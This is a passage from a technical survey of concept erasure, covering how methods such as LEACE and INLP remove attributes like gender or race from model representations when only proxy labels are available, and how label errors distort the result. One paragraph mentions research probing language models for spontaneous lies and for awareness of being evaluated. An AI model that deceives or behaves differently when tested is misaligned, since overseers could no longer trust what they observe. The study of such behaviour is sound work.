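# Erasing a concept from model representations when only proxy labels exist

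## What concept erasure does and where proxy labels come from

Concept erasure edits a machine-learning model's internal representations so that a chosen attribute of the input, called the target concept, can no longer be read from them. The target concept might be the gender of the person a text describes. A representation is the vector of numbers (the activations) that a model computes for an input at some layer. Researchers in natural language processing built most of the methods to deal with gender and racial bias, but they work on any attribute for which someone can supply labels. Often the only available labels are proxy labels, which mark something that tends to occur with the attribute, and the method then removes whatever those labels mark.

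### Gender in a short biography

The standard test case is a set of 397,340 short biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected them for *Bias in Bios* to study how classifiers predict a person's job from the rest of the text. In their invented example, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse. The classifier receives only the text after the sentence that names her job (she graduated from Lehigh University, has experience in patient support, and so on) and should predict "nurse".

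When BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, processes that text, the last layer of the common version outputs a vector of 768 numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from such vectors. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "woman" if the total passes a threshold. The weights form a vector in the same space, and the prediction depends only on how far a biography's vector lies along it. This is what people mean when they say that a model encodes gender as a direction. A simpler way to get a direction is to take the difference between the average vector of the women's biographies and that of the men's, which is called the difference-in-means direction.

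Deleting explicitly gendered words from a text can still leave enough information to predict gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". On a sample where guessing would be right half the time, a classifier working from word counts still identified gender with 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%. Some of the remaining signal came from words like "husband" and "mother", but so many other words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible. Concept erasure therefore edits the vector instead of the text.

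### What goes in, what comes out, and why

An eraser takes a set of representations with a concept label for each, and returns a function that edits representations. Once fitted, the function usually needs no labels, so it also works on new biographies with no recorded gender. Some erasers also accept labels for a task that the edited representations should still support, here predicting occupation.

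Fairness is the oldest reason for erasing a concept. In the biography data, a word-count classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on it would see an even smaller share of women. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) erased gender from BERT's vectors for these biographies. The typical gap between men's and women's recognition rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy on occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the occupation classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

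Privacy is another reason to erase concepts, since sharing a model's vectors can reveal personal information encoded in them. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network only to classify the sentiment of tweets, using data balanced for race. They could still predict the tweet author's race label from the network's vectors with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

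Other researchers erase a concept to find out whether a model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property from BERT's representations and measure whether its predictions get worse. They found that how well a probe reads a property does not correlate with how much the task depends on it, so a model can encode a property without using it. Removing other information along with the concept can easily distort the results of this test. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of a LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not change the loss. With an older erasure method called SAL, the loss rose to 3.24, and anyone who had used only SAL would have attributed the whole increase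 to the removal of part-of-speech information.

Finally, people want to change what a model does. They can steer it by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it runs. For example, they might subtract a direction for deception in the hope of making the output more honest.

### A short history of erasers

The projection methods start with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). The paper worked on word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. It derived a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he" and removed it from words that ought to be neutral, leaving words such as "queen" unchanged. If u is the direction, scaled to length one, the edit replaces a word's vector x with x − (u·x)u, which sets the component of x along u to zero. The method's weaknesses are that a person chooses the pairs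 and that gender also leaves traces along many other directions.

Adversarial training doesn't require such a choice. It trains an encoder so that a second network fails to predict the concept from the encoder's output. But Elazar and Goldberg showed that a new network trained on that output could often still predict the concept, even when the original one could not.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) combined learned directions with projection in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction the classifier used, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until no new classifier does better than guessing. After ten learned directions were removed, a linear classifier could sort words by gender with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after ten hand-picked directions were removed.

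That loop stops when the concept is linearly guarded, meaning that no linear classifier can predict it from the representations better than a constant guess that ignores the input. With equal numbers of men and women, the best linear probe would be right half the time. A nonlinear classifier may still predict the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings and lowered linear accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They also pointed out that guardedness holds over a whole dataset, so a linear classifier may fail to predict gender across all the biographies but succeed on those of nurses alone.

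INLP also removes more dimensions than necessary, since each round removes another one. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replaced the 35 rounds with a single projection along the difference-in-means direction. They got comparable linear guarding and disturbed the remaining space less, although INLP did better on one test of word associations. Belrose and colleagues then explained why one step can be enough, by proving that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all its classes have the same average representation. Their closed-form method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still do better than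 always guessing the most common tag.

Recent methods try to stop nonlinear probes from recovering the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trains a series of encoders that gradually reduce a measure of linear and nonlinear dependence between representation and concept. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) repeatedly moves each vector in the direction that weakens a nonlinear probe, but only within the region that ordinary inputs occupy, to preserve other concepts. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder whose output is meant to be independent of the concept, and a decoder that must rebuild the original vector from that output and the concept label. The same decoder can steer the representation when given a different label. MANCE and the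 method of Simai and colleagues both outperform Obliviator, and the latter does so on the biographies without any occupation labels.

Simai and colleagues also prove that their scheme erases the concept completely and keeps everything else if reconstruction is perfect and the concept is statistically independent of the rest of the content. Gender and profession are not independent in data where one surgeon in seven is a woman. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are idealised, and in their simulations small departures from them did little harm.

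Advances in concept erasure have not improved the labels. LEACE equalises the average representations of the labelled classes, and newer methods reduce the representations' dependence on the labels. If the labels record something other than the target concept, the guarantee applies to that instead.

### Labels that stand in for the target

A proxy label is an available label that is used in place of the target concept but only partly agrees with it. X denotes the representation, Z the target concept, L the proxy label, and W the label of a task to preserve. For a yes-or-no concept, two flip rates describe the disagreement between L and Z: a = P(L=1|Z=0) is the share of cases without the concept that the proxy marks as having it, and b = P(L=0|Z=1) is the share of cases with the concept that the proxy misses. Gold labels are trusted labels of Z, usually available for few examples or none.

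Established benchmarks rely on proxy labels, as does work on new concepts that are hard to label. For the biography data, De-Arteaga and colleagues did not ask people their gender but inferred it from the pronouns, reasoning that such texts are usually written by their subjects or by people who know them. They call the result "(likely) self-identified binary gender", and they concede that a binary label erases people who do not fit it and that they cannot be sure who wrote the texts. Later work uses the same labels. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), for instance, relies on the pronouns because the data has no self-identified gender. The pronoun is probably a close proxy, but it is also a word in the text that the model reads, so part of the difference between the two classes' vectors comes from the pronoun itself.

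In the word-embedding experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the 7,500 words furthest in the "he" direction on the line between "she" and "he" as male, and the 7,500 furthest in the "she" direction as female. The label is therefore a linear function of the representation, so the perfect accuracy before erasure follows from the labelling and is little evidence about gender.

The difference between a proxy label and its target is most visible for race. Many erasure papers use DIAL, a corpus of tweets that goes back to *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016). They took 59.2 million tweets with location data from 2.8 million users, looked up the racial make-up of the census area each tweet came from (typically 600 to 3,000 residents), and averaged the figures for each user. They call these averages a "rough proxy" for the demographics of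 the user and the neighbourhood. A statistical model then combined the averages with the words of the tweets to find language associated with each group. They were studying African-American English, a dialect, and they state explicitly that not all African-Americans speak it and not all its speakers are African-American.

Elazar and Goldberg turned this into a race label. They kept tweets that the model categorised with more than 80% confidence, then labelled those in African-American English as written by Black authors and those in Standard American English as written by white authors. They warn that the labels are therefore highly correlated with the language of the tweets, which they call an "extreme case". Filtering for confidence may make this problem worse, since it favours tweets with the most marked dialect, and Black authors who write standard English are the most likely to be dropped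 or mislabelled.

For gender and age, Elazar and Goldberg used another Twitter dataset, PAN16. Its annotators judged the gender of 436 users by name and photograph and discarded unclear cases. Some of the ages come from the year a user started a degree. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, note that sensitive labels are hard to obtain at scale and sometimes unavailable. One of their baselines assigns gender by counting words stereotypically associated with men or women, which they expect to be harder to do for age or race. Even the part-of-speech labels in the LLaMA experiment came from an automatic tagger.

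Research on language model behaviour also uses proxy labels. For deception, a convenient proxy is whether the model was instructed to lie. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) labelled responses in the instructed setting by the instruction in the prompt, but needed a second model to judge uninstructed lies. For awareness of being tested, researchers commonly contrast benchmark questions with chat messages. Devbunova (2026) objects in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that the two differ in layout as well as purpose. Prompts that openly announce an evaluation are another option, but *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that there are many such prompts and no rule for choosing among them.

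### Two ways to fail

Suppose an eraser removes from the tweet vectors everything that distinguishes African-American English from Standard American English. A Black author who writes standard English may still mention places or events from which a probe could infer race. Residual leakage is information about the target concept that someone can still read after erasure. It can occur even with perfect labels if the eraser is too weak for the probe, as with the 85.0% that remained after INLP. A poor label adds a second source of leakage, which a stronger eraser can't fix.

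The same edit also removes dialect information from every author's vectors, including those of white authors who write African-American English. A system that needs to recognise the dialect to parse a sentence correctly would perform worse, and the edit would do nothing to hide those authors' race. This is proxy-specific erasure, which removes information that separates the proxy's classes but is not part of the target concept.

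Avitan and colleagues score erasers on two similar measures, target leakage (how well a new probe predicts the erased concept) and surgicality (how well other concepts survive). Target leakage can be misleading when the labels are proxies. If dialect labels stand in for race and are the only labels available for both erasing and testing, a probe at chance level shows that dialect is gone, but race may still be predictable from the vectors.

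## Finding out how the proxy differs from the target

Two equally accurate proxy labels can have very different effects on an eraser. If a proxy's mistakes are random, a linear eraser can still remove the target concept, but if they follow some other feature of the input, the eraser will also remove part of that feature. The first step is therefore to find out what kind of mistakes the proxy makes. A small set of gold labels works best for this, though some estimates are possible without any.

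### Five kinds of error

Random flips are the simplest kind. Some organisations protect privacy by reversing each person's answer with a fixed probability before storing it. Whether a label is wrong then depends only on chance, and the flip rates a and b are equal.

The error rates can also differ between the classes. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) created such labels for photographs of faces by reversing 20% of a gender classifier's labels in one class and none in the other. The mistakes are still random within each class, but one class looks smaller than it is.

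Errors that depend on the features are harder to deal with. Researchers in the United States often infer race from surnames, and most married women there take their husband's surname. Dasanaike (2026) points out in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* that an Asian woman who takes a white husband's surname is likely to be labeled "white". These errors are concentrated among women who married someone of another race, and those women may differ from other Asian women in ways that are visible in a text or profile.

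Labels can also be missing or lump several groups together. In their literature survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. They add that some people withhold their gender when applying for jobs in a field dominated by the opposite gender, so the people with labels are not a random sample. A label that separates only Black from non-Black people puts white, Asian and Hispanic people in one class, so fitting an eraser to it does not target the differences among those three groups.

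Finally, a label can accurately record something other than the target. When a Lebanese woman marries, the authorities transfer her registration to her husband's home locality, and she votes on his list. Dasanaike found 10.1% of women on the list of a religious sect other than their own, compared with 1.5% of men. These women's lists correctly record where they vote but give the wrong sect. Whether a mismatch matters depends on what one wants to erase. Wang and colleagues note that dialect may be the most important label for auditing a toxic-language classifier, whereas a legal audit might need race.

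### Filling in the flip-rate table

Race labels inferred from surname and address make a good worked example because some US states also ask voters to report their race. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each race, it multiplies the share of people with the surname who are of that race by the share of that race's population living in the person's area, then rescales the results to sum to one. This is valid only if surname and address are independent among people of the same race. A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names.

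Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, ran BIFSG on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina and gave each voter the most probable race. Taking self-reported race as the gold label, and merging their five categories into two, gives this table:

| | Reported Black (Z=1) | Reported another race (Z=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black (L=1) | 280,480 | 99,201 |
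| Labelled another race (L=0) | 153,345 | 1,318,832 |
| Total | 433,825 | 1,418,033 |

Each flip rate is a share of a column total, so a = 99,201 / 1,418,033 = 0.070, b = 153,345 / 433,825 = 0.353, and r = 1 − 0.070 − 0.353 = 0.577. r is also the share of Black voters the proxy marks as Black (64.7%) minus the share of other voters it marks as Black (7.0%). It is 1 for a perfect proxy, 0 for a useless one, and negative for one that tends to reverse the classes. Overall, 86.4% of these two-way labels are correct, even though the proxy misses more than a third of Black voters.

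It is easy to divide by the wrong total. Xin and colleagues give the accuracy for Black voters as 73.9%, but that is the share of voters labelled Black who reported being Black. Checking, say, 200 examples from each proxy class can lead to the same mistake, because it measures P(Z|L) and the flip rates are P(L|Z). The class sizes are needed to convert one to the other: b = P(Z=1|L=0) × P(L=0) / P(Z=1). For the North Carolina voters, this gives 10.4% × 79.5% / 23.4%, or 35.3% again.

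With the same underlying rates, 200 gold examples from each true class would be enough to show that the proxy is informative and that its two flip rates differ. The 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for b, 4 points for a, and 0.08 for r.

### Testing whether the errors are random

The flip-rate table cannot show whether the errors are random. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example in which a rich neighbourhood has 70 residents of one race and 30 of another, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. Labelling people by the majority race of their neighbourhood gives flip rates of 30% in both directions. If a bank approves every loan in the rich neighbourhood and none in the poor one, the true gap in approval rates between the races is 40 percentage points, but the gap between the labelled groups is 100 points. Random errors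 at the same rates would produce an identical flip-rate table but shrink the measured gap to 16 points.

Random label error means that the proxy label L is independent of the representation X once Z is fixed, or P(L|X,Z) = P(L|Z). We can test this within each class by training a probe on gold examples with Z=1 to predict L from X, scoring it on held-out examples, and repeating the process for Z=0. If the probe beats chance in either class, X contains information about which examples are mislabelled, so the errors are not random. In the invented town, a probe that could recover income from X would predict the proxy label perfectly within each race.

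Accuracy is a poor score for this test. Among non-Black voters in North Carolina, a probe that always predicted "not labelled Black" would be right 93% of the time. The AUC is a better score. It is the probability that the probe ranks a random example with L=1 above a random one with L=0, so random guessing gives 0.5. Repeatedly shuffling the proxy labels within the class and refitting the probe shows how far above 0.5 the AUC can get by chance.

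A failure to beat chance is weaker evidence than a success. At the North Carolina rates, 200 gold examples per class would include about 71 mislabelled Black voters but only 14 mislabelled voters of other races, which is very few for fitting a probe with 768 weights. It makes sense to start by comparing error rates across the values of a few suspected features, such as text length or the area a person lives in. Where researchers can write new examples, they can also vary the suspected feature separately from the target, for instance by putting benchmark questions into a chat format.

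Errors concentrated in a small part of the data can also be easy to miss. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, built an artificial feature that was related to group membership only within one narrow range of values. In that range 78% of cases belonged to the group, compared with 20% overall, but the AUC was only 0.52. A proxy could similarly be wrong about most people in one small town while the test for the whole class showed almost nothing, so error rates in narrow slices are worth checking too.

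### How race proxies fail in practice

Chen, Kallus and colleagues recount that US regulators relied on BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. BISG's errors have therefore received more scrutiny than those of most proxies, and they are clearly not random.

One reason, seen in the North Carolina data, is that the method tends to assign people to the group that dominates their area. Xin and colleagues compared 100 ZIP codes and found that for every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond what the statewide share would predict, the proxy's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count. The flip rates therefore vary by place, and anything in a representation that reflects where someone lives can help predict the proxy's mistakes.

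They also matched each voter to the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code. This amounts to a within-class test with a single feature. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If the proxy's errors had been random within each race, the gap measured with proxy labels would have been $1.71, but it was $3.42. So, on average, people labelled Black had higher premiums than people of the same race labelled white.

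Keeping only confident labels can increase bias. Chen, Kallus and colleagues labelled about 17 million mortgage applications by the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract, and compared the results with the race applicants had reported. The labels exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% tended to increase the exaggeration, and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. A strict threshold keeps mostly the Black applicants who live in heavily Black tracts, and they had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere. The confidence filter used for Elazar and Goldberg's race labels for tweets could cause a similar problem.

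Dasanaike used voter files from six states that record self-reported race to measure how married names affect accuracy. BIFSG correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. About 13% of the Asian women shared a surname with a partner of another race, and excluding them roughly halved the accuracy gap between men and women. Much of the error comes from the married name itself. North Carolina also records voters' previous surnames, and among women who had taken the name of a partner of another race, using the previous surname raised accuracy from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women and from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women.

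These women also differ politically from others of their race. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. This violates the assumption behind BIRDiE, a standard correction, that the outcome is unrelated to surname once race and location are fixed. BIRDiE estimated the gap between Asian women and men in Democratic registration at 9.4 percentage points, when the true gap was 5.2. Dasanaike found in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) that the method also overestimates racial gaps in outcomes that vary strongly with geography, though it did well on racial gaps in party registration.

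A more accurate proxy could easily be worse for concept erasure if its errors are concentrated in one recognisable group. In the Lebanese data, adding a woman's registered locality to her name raised the accuracy of the predicted sect from 67.1% to 82.6% across all women, but lowered it from 52.0% to 29.4% for women registered on another sect's list. The remaining errors were concentrated in that group.

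### Estimating the table without gold labels

If there are no gold labels at all, several weak proxies can partly make up for them. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that independent proxies can only agree more often than chance because they all track the same target. Suppose there are three proxies, L₁, L₂ and L₃, with the same flip rates, and that their mistakes are independent of each other once Z is fixed. Let π be the unknown share of cases with Z=1. Then:

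- P(L₁=1) = π(1−b) + (1−π)a
- P(L₁=L₂=1) = π(1−b)² + (1−π)a²
- P(L₁=L₂=L₃=1) = π(1−b)³ + (1−π)a³

The left-hand sides are frequencies that can be counted in unlabelled data. That leaves three equations for the three unknowns π, a and b, which is why the minimum number of proxies is three. Swapping the names of the two classes produces the same frequencies, so the equations alone don't determine which class is which. Assuming that the proxies are better than chance (a + b < 1, so r is positive) resolves this.

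Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Under the equations above, the covariance between two proxies is π(1−π)r², so the more they agree beyond chance, the larger the estimate of r. Shared mistakes also increase agreement, so they usually make the proxies look more accurate than they are. For example, three race classifiers that all use surnames would mislabel the same married women, and these shared errors would tend to inflate the accuracy in the estimated table.

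Zhu and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. They measured the racial gap in the predictions of seven models, using three classifiers that guess race from names and are right 68.85% of the time on average. The uncorrected proxy labels gave errors of 41% to 51% of the true gap. Correcting with the estimated table of flip rates reduced the errors to between 11% and 31%, even though the three classifiers' mistakes probably overlap. When they estimated a separate table for each predicted outcome, which allows the flip rates to vary with the prediction, the errors ranged from 15% to 45%, and for two models they were slightly larger than with no correction.

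For the face photographs, the researchers added the label noise themselves, so they could ensure it was independent. With the noisiest labels, which were right 58% of the time, the error fell from 78% to 20% with separate tables and to 9% with a single table for the whole dataset. But with the most accurate labels, the single table raised the error from 7% to 21%, so correcting a fairly good proxy with a rough estimate of the flip rates can be worse than leaving it uncorrected.

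They suggest checking independence with a chi-squared test on the proxies' predictions. This is only a rough guide, since proxies that track the same target should be correlated even when their mistakes are independent. A proper check has to compare the proxies within each true class, which again requires gold labels, so even a few dozen would be valuable alongside the three proxies. Even a correct table wouldn't show whether the errors depend on X.

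### Correcting labels that were flipped for privacy

Flips added for privacy are the most favourable case, because the data collectors choose the flip rate. Under local differential privacy, a yes-or-no attribute is reversed with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1 the flip rate is 26.9% and r is 0.46, and with ε = 0.5 the rate is 37.8% and r is 0.24.

*When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting where 80% of the training examples have labels flipped in this way and the other 20% have clean labels. Its method, FairSP, first trains a classifier to predict the flipped label from a person's other features. Averaging this classifier's output over the clean examples in each true class gives an estimate of the flip-rate table. FairSP then trains a second classifier to predict the true attribute. On clean examples, this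 classifier's output is trained to match the label directly. On flipped examples, the output is first passed through the estimated table, and the result is trained to match the flipped label. The second classifier then relabels the flipped examples, and an adversarial network uses all the labels to make an income or risk prediction fairer.

FairSP's method of estimating the table works only if the other features nearly determine the attribute. If they barely predict a person's gender, for example, the first classifier gives similar outputs for men and women, and the method overestimates how often labels are flipped. Computing the rate from ε is safer whenever ε is available.

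The gains from correction varied between datasets. On ADULT, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, Chen, Liang and colleagues measured the difference between men and women in how often the model correctly identified high earners. At ε = 0.5, the gap was 5.3 percentage points with no debiasing, 4.1 with only the clean labels, 3.4 with clean and flipped labels mixed without correction, and 2.3 with FairSP. On COMPAS, with race as the attribute, the gap was 12.1 points with FairSP and 12.2 with uncorrected mixing, so correction made practically no difference. These figures are averages over five runs, and the ADULT figure for FairSP varied by about 1.2 points between runs.

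FairSP's fairness on ADULT stayed relatively stable even when only 0.02% of the training labels, about five people's, were clean. Five people are too few to estimate flip rates reliably, so part of the benefit may come from replacing noisy labels with a classifier's smoother predictions.

That replacement can make concept erasure harder, because a corrected label is a prediction from a person's other features, and any mistakes that remain will usually depend on those features. A woman in a mostly male occupation, for example, is more likely than other women to get the label "man". A linear eraser can cope with the original random flips, but correction may turn them into errors that it can't handle. Chen, Liang and colleagues' proof that FairSP leads to equal treatment rules out this problem by assuming that, among people with a positive outcome, the corrected label is independent of the encoder's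 output once the true attribute is fixed. Anyone who corrects labels before erasing a concept should repeat the within-class test on the corrected labels, using clean examples that weren't used in the correction.

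## Linear erasure with a proxy label

A linear eraser uses labels only to estimate the covariance between each coordinate of the representation and the label. These covariances form a vector, Cov(X,L). A proxy label's effect on the eraser depends on the angle between this vector and Cov(X,Z), the vector that gold labels would give. Random labeling errors shorten the vector without changing its direction, but errors that follow some other feature tilt it toward that feature.

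### The LEACE algorithm

LEACE needs the average representation μ, the covariance matrix Σ of X, and Cov(X,L). Only Cov(X,L) involves labels. The edit then has four steps:

1. Whiten the vector by subtracting μ and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2). In the new coordinates every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Multiply Cov(X,L) by Σ^(−1/2) too, and scale the result to length one. This is the direction to erase.
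3. Project it out, by setting the whitened vector's component along that direction to zero.
4. Undo the whitening by multiplying by Σ^(1/2) and adding μ back.

For a yes-or-no label, these steps reduce to one formula. With c for Cov(X,L), the edited vector is

x′ = x − c · s(x) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c), where s(x) = cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

The score s(x) is, up to a constant, the prediction of L from an ordinary least-squares regression on x. The vector c is the difference-in-means direction multiplied by P(L=1)·P(L=0). So LEACE predicts the label from x and moves x along the difference-in-means direction by an amount proportional to the prediction.

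*LEACE* gives an example of why this is better than deleting a direction. Let X₁ and Z be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. Cov(X,Z) lies entirely along X₂, so an ordinary projection sets X₂ to zero, which is a mean squared change of 2. The regression predicts Z as X₂ − X₁. LEACE subtracts that prediction from X₂ and returns (X₁, X₁), which contains no information about Z, with a mean squared change of only 1.

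Such an edit can make vectors longer. When Belrose and colleagues first tried erasing part of speech at every layer of a language model, the vectors in some models grew until the computation broke down. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an ordinary projection wherever the total variance would otherwise increase.

After the edit, Cov(X′,L) is zero, so X′ has the same average in every class of L, and L is linearly guarded. This means that no linear predictor of L has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the logistic loss. The same is not guaranteed for Z. Even for L, a linear classifier may still be right slightly more than half the time, because classification error is not a convex loss.

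The guarantee also holds only on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) estimates how far apart the class averages remain on new data. If the eraser was fitted on n examples with d dimensions, and a share p of them had L=1, the squared distance in whitened coordinates is about (d−1)/(n·p·(1−p)). For BERT's 768 dimensions and balanced classes, reducing this to 0.1 takes about 31,000 examples, and a probe along the remaining direction would then have an AUC of 0.59. With 400 examples, the AUC could be as high as 0.97. A few hundred gold labels are therefore too few to fit LEACE in that many dimensions, and a large set of proxy labels may well do better despite its errors.

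Erasure can work much less well on new data than on the data used to fit the eraser. He et al. erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of X-rays, using a version of LEACE that works separately within each diagnosis. Among patients without a collapsed lung, a linear attacker had an AUC of 0.50 on images used to fit the eraser and 0.65 on images from new patients. Only 170 of those patients' images showed a tube.

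### What label errors do to the covariance

The law of total covariance splits Cov(X,L) into a part within the true classes and a part between them:

Cov(X,L) = E[Cov(X,L|Z)] + Cov(E[X|Z], E[L|Z]).

The proxy is 1 with probability a when Z=0 and with probability 1−b when Z=1, so E[L|Z] = a + (1−a−b)Z = a + rZ. The constant a has no covariance with anything, which leaves r·Cov(X,Z) as the part between the classes. Hence

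Cov(X,L) = r·Cov(X,Z) + E[Cov(X,L|Z)].

The term r·Cov(X,Z) is the covariance that gold labels would give, multiplied by r. The term E[Cov(X,L|Z)] measures how the representation varies with the proxy among examples in the same true class, and any proxy-specific erasure comes from this term. He et al. apply the same law to a task label W to separate out the part of Cov(X,Z) that reflects only the task.

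With random label error, the proxy L is independent of X within each true class, so E[Cov(X,L|Z)] is zero and Cov(X,L) = r·Cov(X,Z). LEACE rescales this vector to length one, so the magnitude of r has no effect. With unlimited data, the eraser fitted on L is therefore identical to the one fitted on Z for any nonzero r, including negative values, and fitting it doesn't require knowing a or b.

Errors can depend on X and still leave the direction unchanged. E[Cov(X,L|Z)] is a weighted sum over the true classes. Each term is the average representation of the examples labelled 1 minus that of the examples labelled 0, weighted by P(Z=z)·P(L=1|Z=z)·P(L=0|Z=z). Suppose a labeller makes more mistakes on short biographies but mislabels men and women equally often. Then women labelled "woman" have longer biographies on average than women labelled "man", while men labelled "woman" have shorter ones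 than men labelled "man". If the classes are the same size, the two differences cancel and LEACE is unaffected, although a within-class probe could detect that the errors depend on length.

A feature that pushes the label in the same direction in both classes is a bigger problem, because its contributions from the two classes add up. For example, living in a mostly Black neighbourhood makes the label "Black" more likely for both Black and non-Black voters. So when the within-class test shows that errors depend on X, the weighted sum of these contributions is worth computing before ruling out a linear eraser. At the North Carolina flip rates, the two classes get nearly equal weights, 0.054 for Black voters and 0.050 for everyone else.

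### Random errors cost data

Random label errors make the estimate noisier. Flipping labels multiplies the covariance by r but leaves the sampling error about the same size, so the relative error grows by a factor of 1/r. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so matching the precision of gold labels takes about 1/r² times as many examples. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% symmetric flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. For labels flipped for privacy, it is 4.7 times at ε = 1 and about 17 times at ε = 0.5. At 20% flips, the BERT calculation would need roughly 85,000 examples instead of 31,000.

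The same results appeared earlier in work on classification with noisy labels. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) studies a classifier that assigns each input to the class it resembles most on average. Flipping labels at rate σ multiplies the vector that defines this classifier by 1−2σ, so its decisions don't change.

Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, allow a different flip rate in each class. They prove that for many common losses, a linear classifier depends on the labels only through one vector, the average of input times label. They derive an unbiased estimate of that vector from noisy labels. Their error bound contains a term proportional to 1/r, which agrees with the 1/r² rule for data. Unlike LEACE, their estimate requires the flip rates, because their vector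 equals the covariance plus a multiple of the average input, and unequal flip rates change that multiple. LEACE subtracts the average input first, so only the covariance remains.

Erasers that train a classifier to find their direction, such as INLP, are less well protected against label noise. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a dataset, constructed by Long and Servedio, of three distinct points in a plane on which any rate of random flips above zero reduces a large family of standard linear classifiers to guessing. The damage is usually smaller on real data. Patrini and colleagues trained an uncorrected linear classifier on eight small datasets, and flipping 20% of the labels in both classes raised its test error by at most 7 percentage points. With 20% flipped in one class and 40% in the other, the error rose by 4 to 21 points, and their correction kept the increase to 8 points or less.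 These figures measure accuracy, but a classifier can predict well from a direction that is somewhat off, and an eraser that removes that direction leaves part of the concept in the representation.

### Merged categories leave directions behind

When a concept has k classes, Cov(X,Z) has one column per class, and the columns span up to k−1 directions, so LEACE removed 17 dimensions for 18 part-of-speech tags. If the labels distinguished only nouns, verbs and everything else, LEACE would remove two dimensions, and the tags' average representations would still differ along up to 15 others.

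For example, suppose three equally large groups have average vectors that form an equilateral triangle in whitened coordinates, and the label only separates group A from groups B and C. LEACE removes the direction from A's average to the midpoint between the averages of B and C. This moves A's average onto that midpoint, so no linear probe can tell A from the other two groups combined. But the distance between the averages of B and C stays the same, because the line between them is perpendicular to the erased direction.

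The covariance identity covers this case if r is replaced by a table T, with a row for each true class and a column for each label, whose entries are the probabilities of each label given each class. When mistakes are random, Cov(X,L) = Cov(X,Z)·T. The eraser removes everything it should if the rows of T are linearly independent. With two classes, this means that r isn't 0, because r is the determinant of T. Merging B and C gives those classes identical rows, and an automatic tagger that can't distinguish adjectives from adverbs does the same to those two classes. In both cases, some directions disappear from Cov(X,L), and more data with the same labels won't restore them. The eraser still removes nothing outside the target's own directions.

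### Errors that follow a feature

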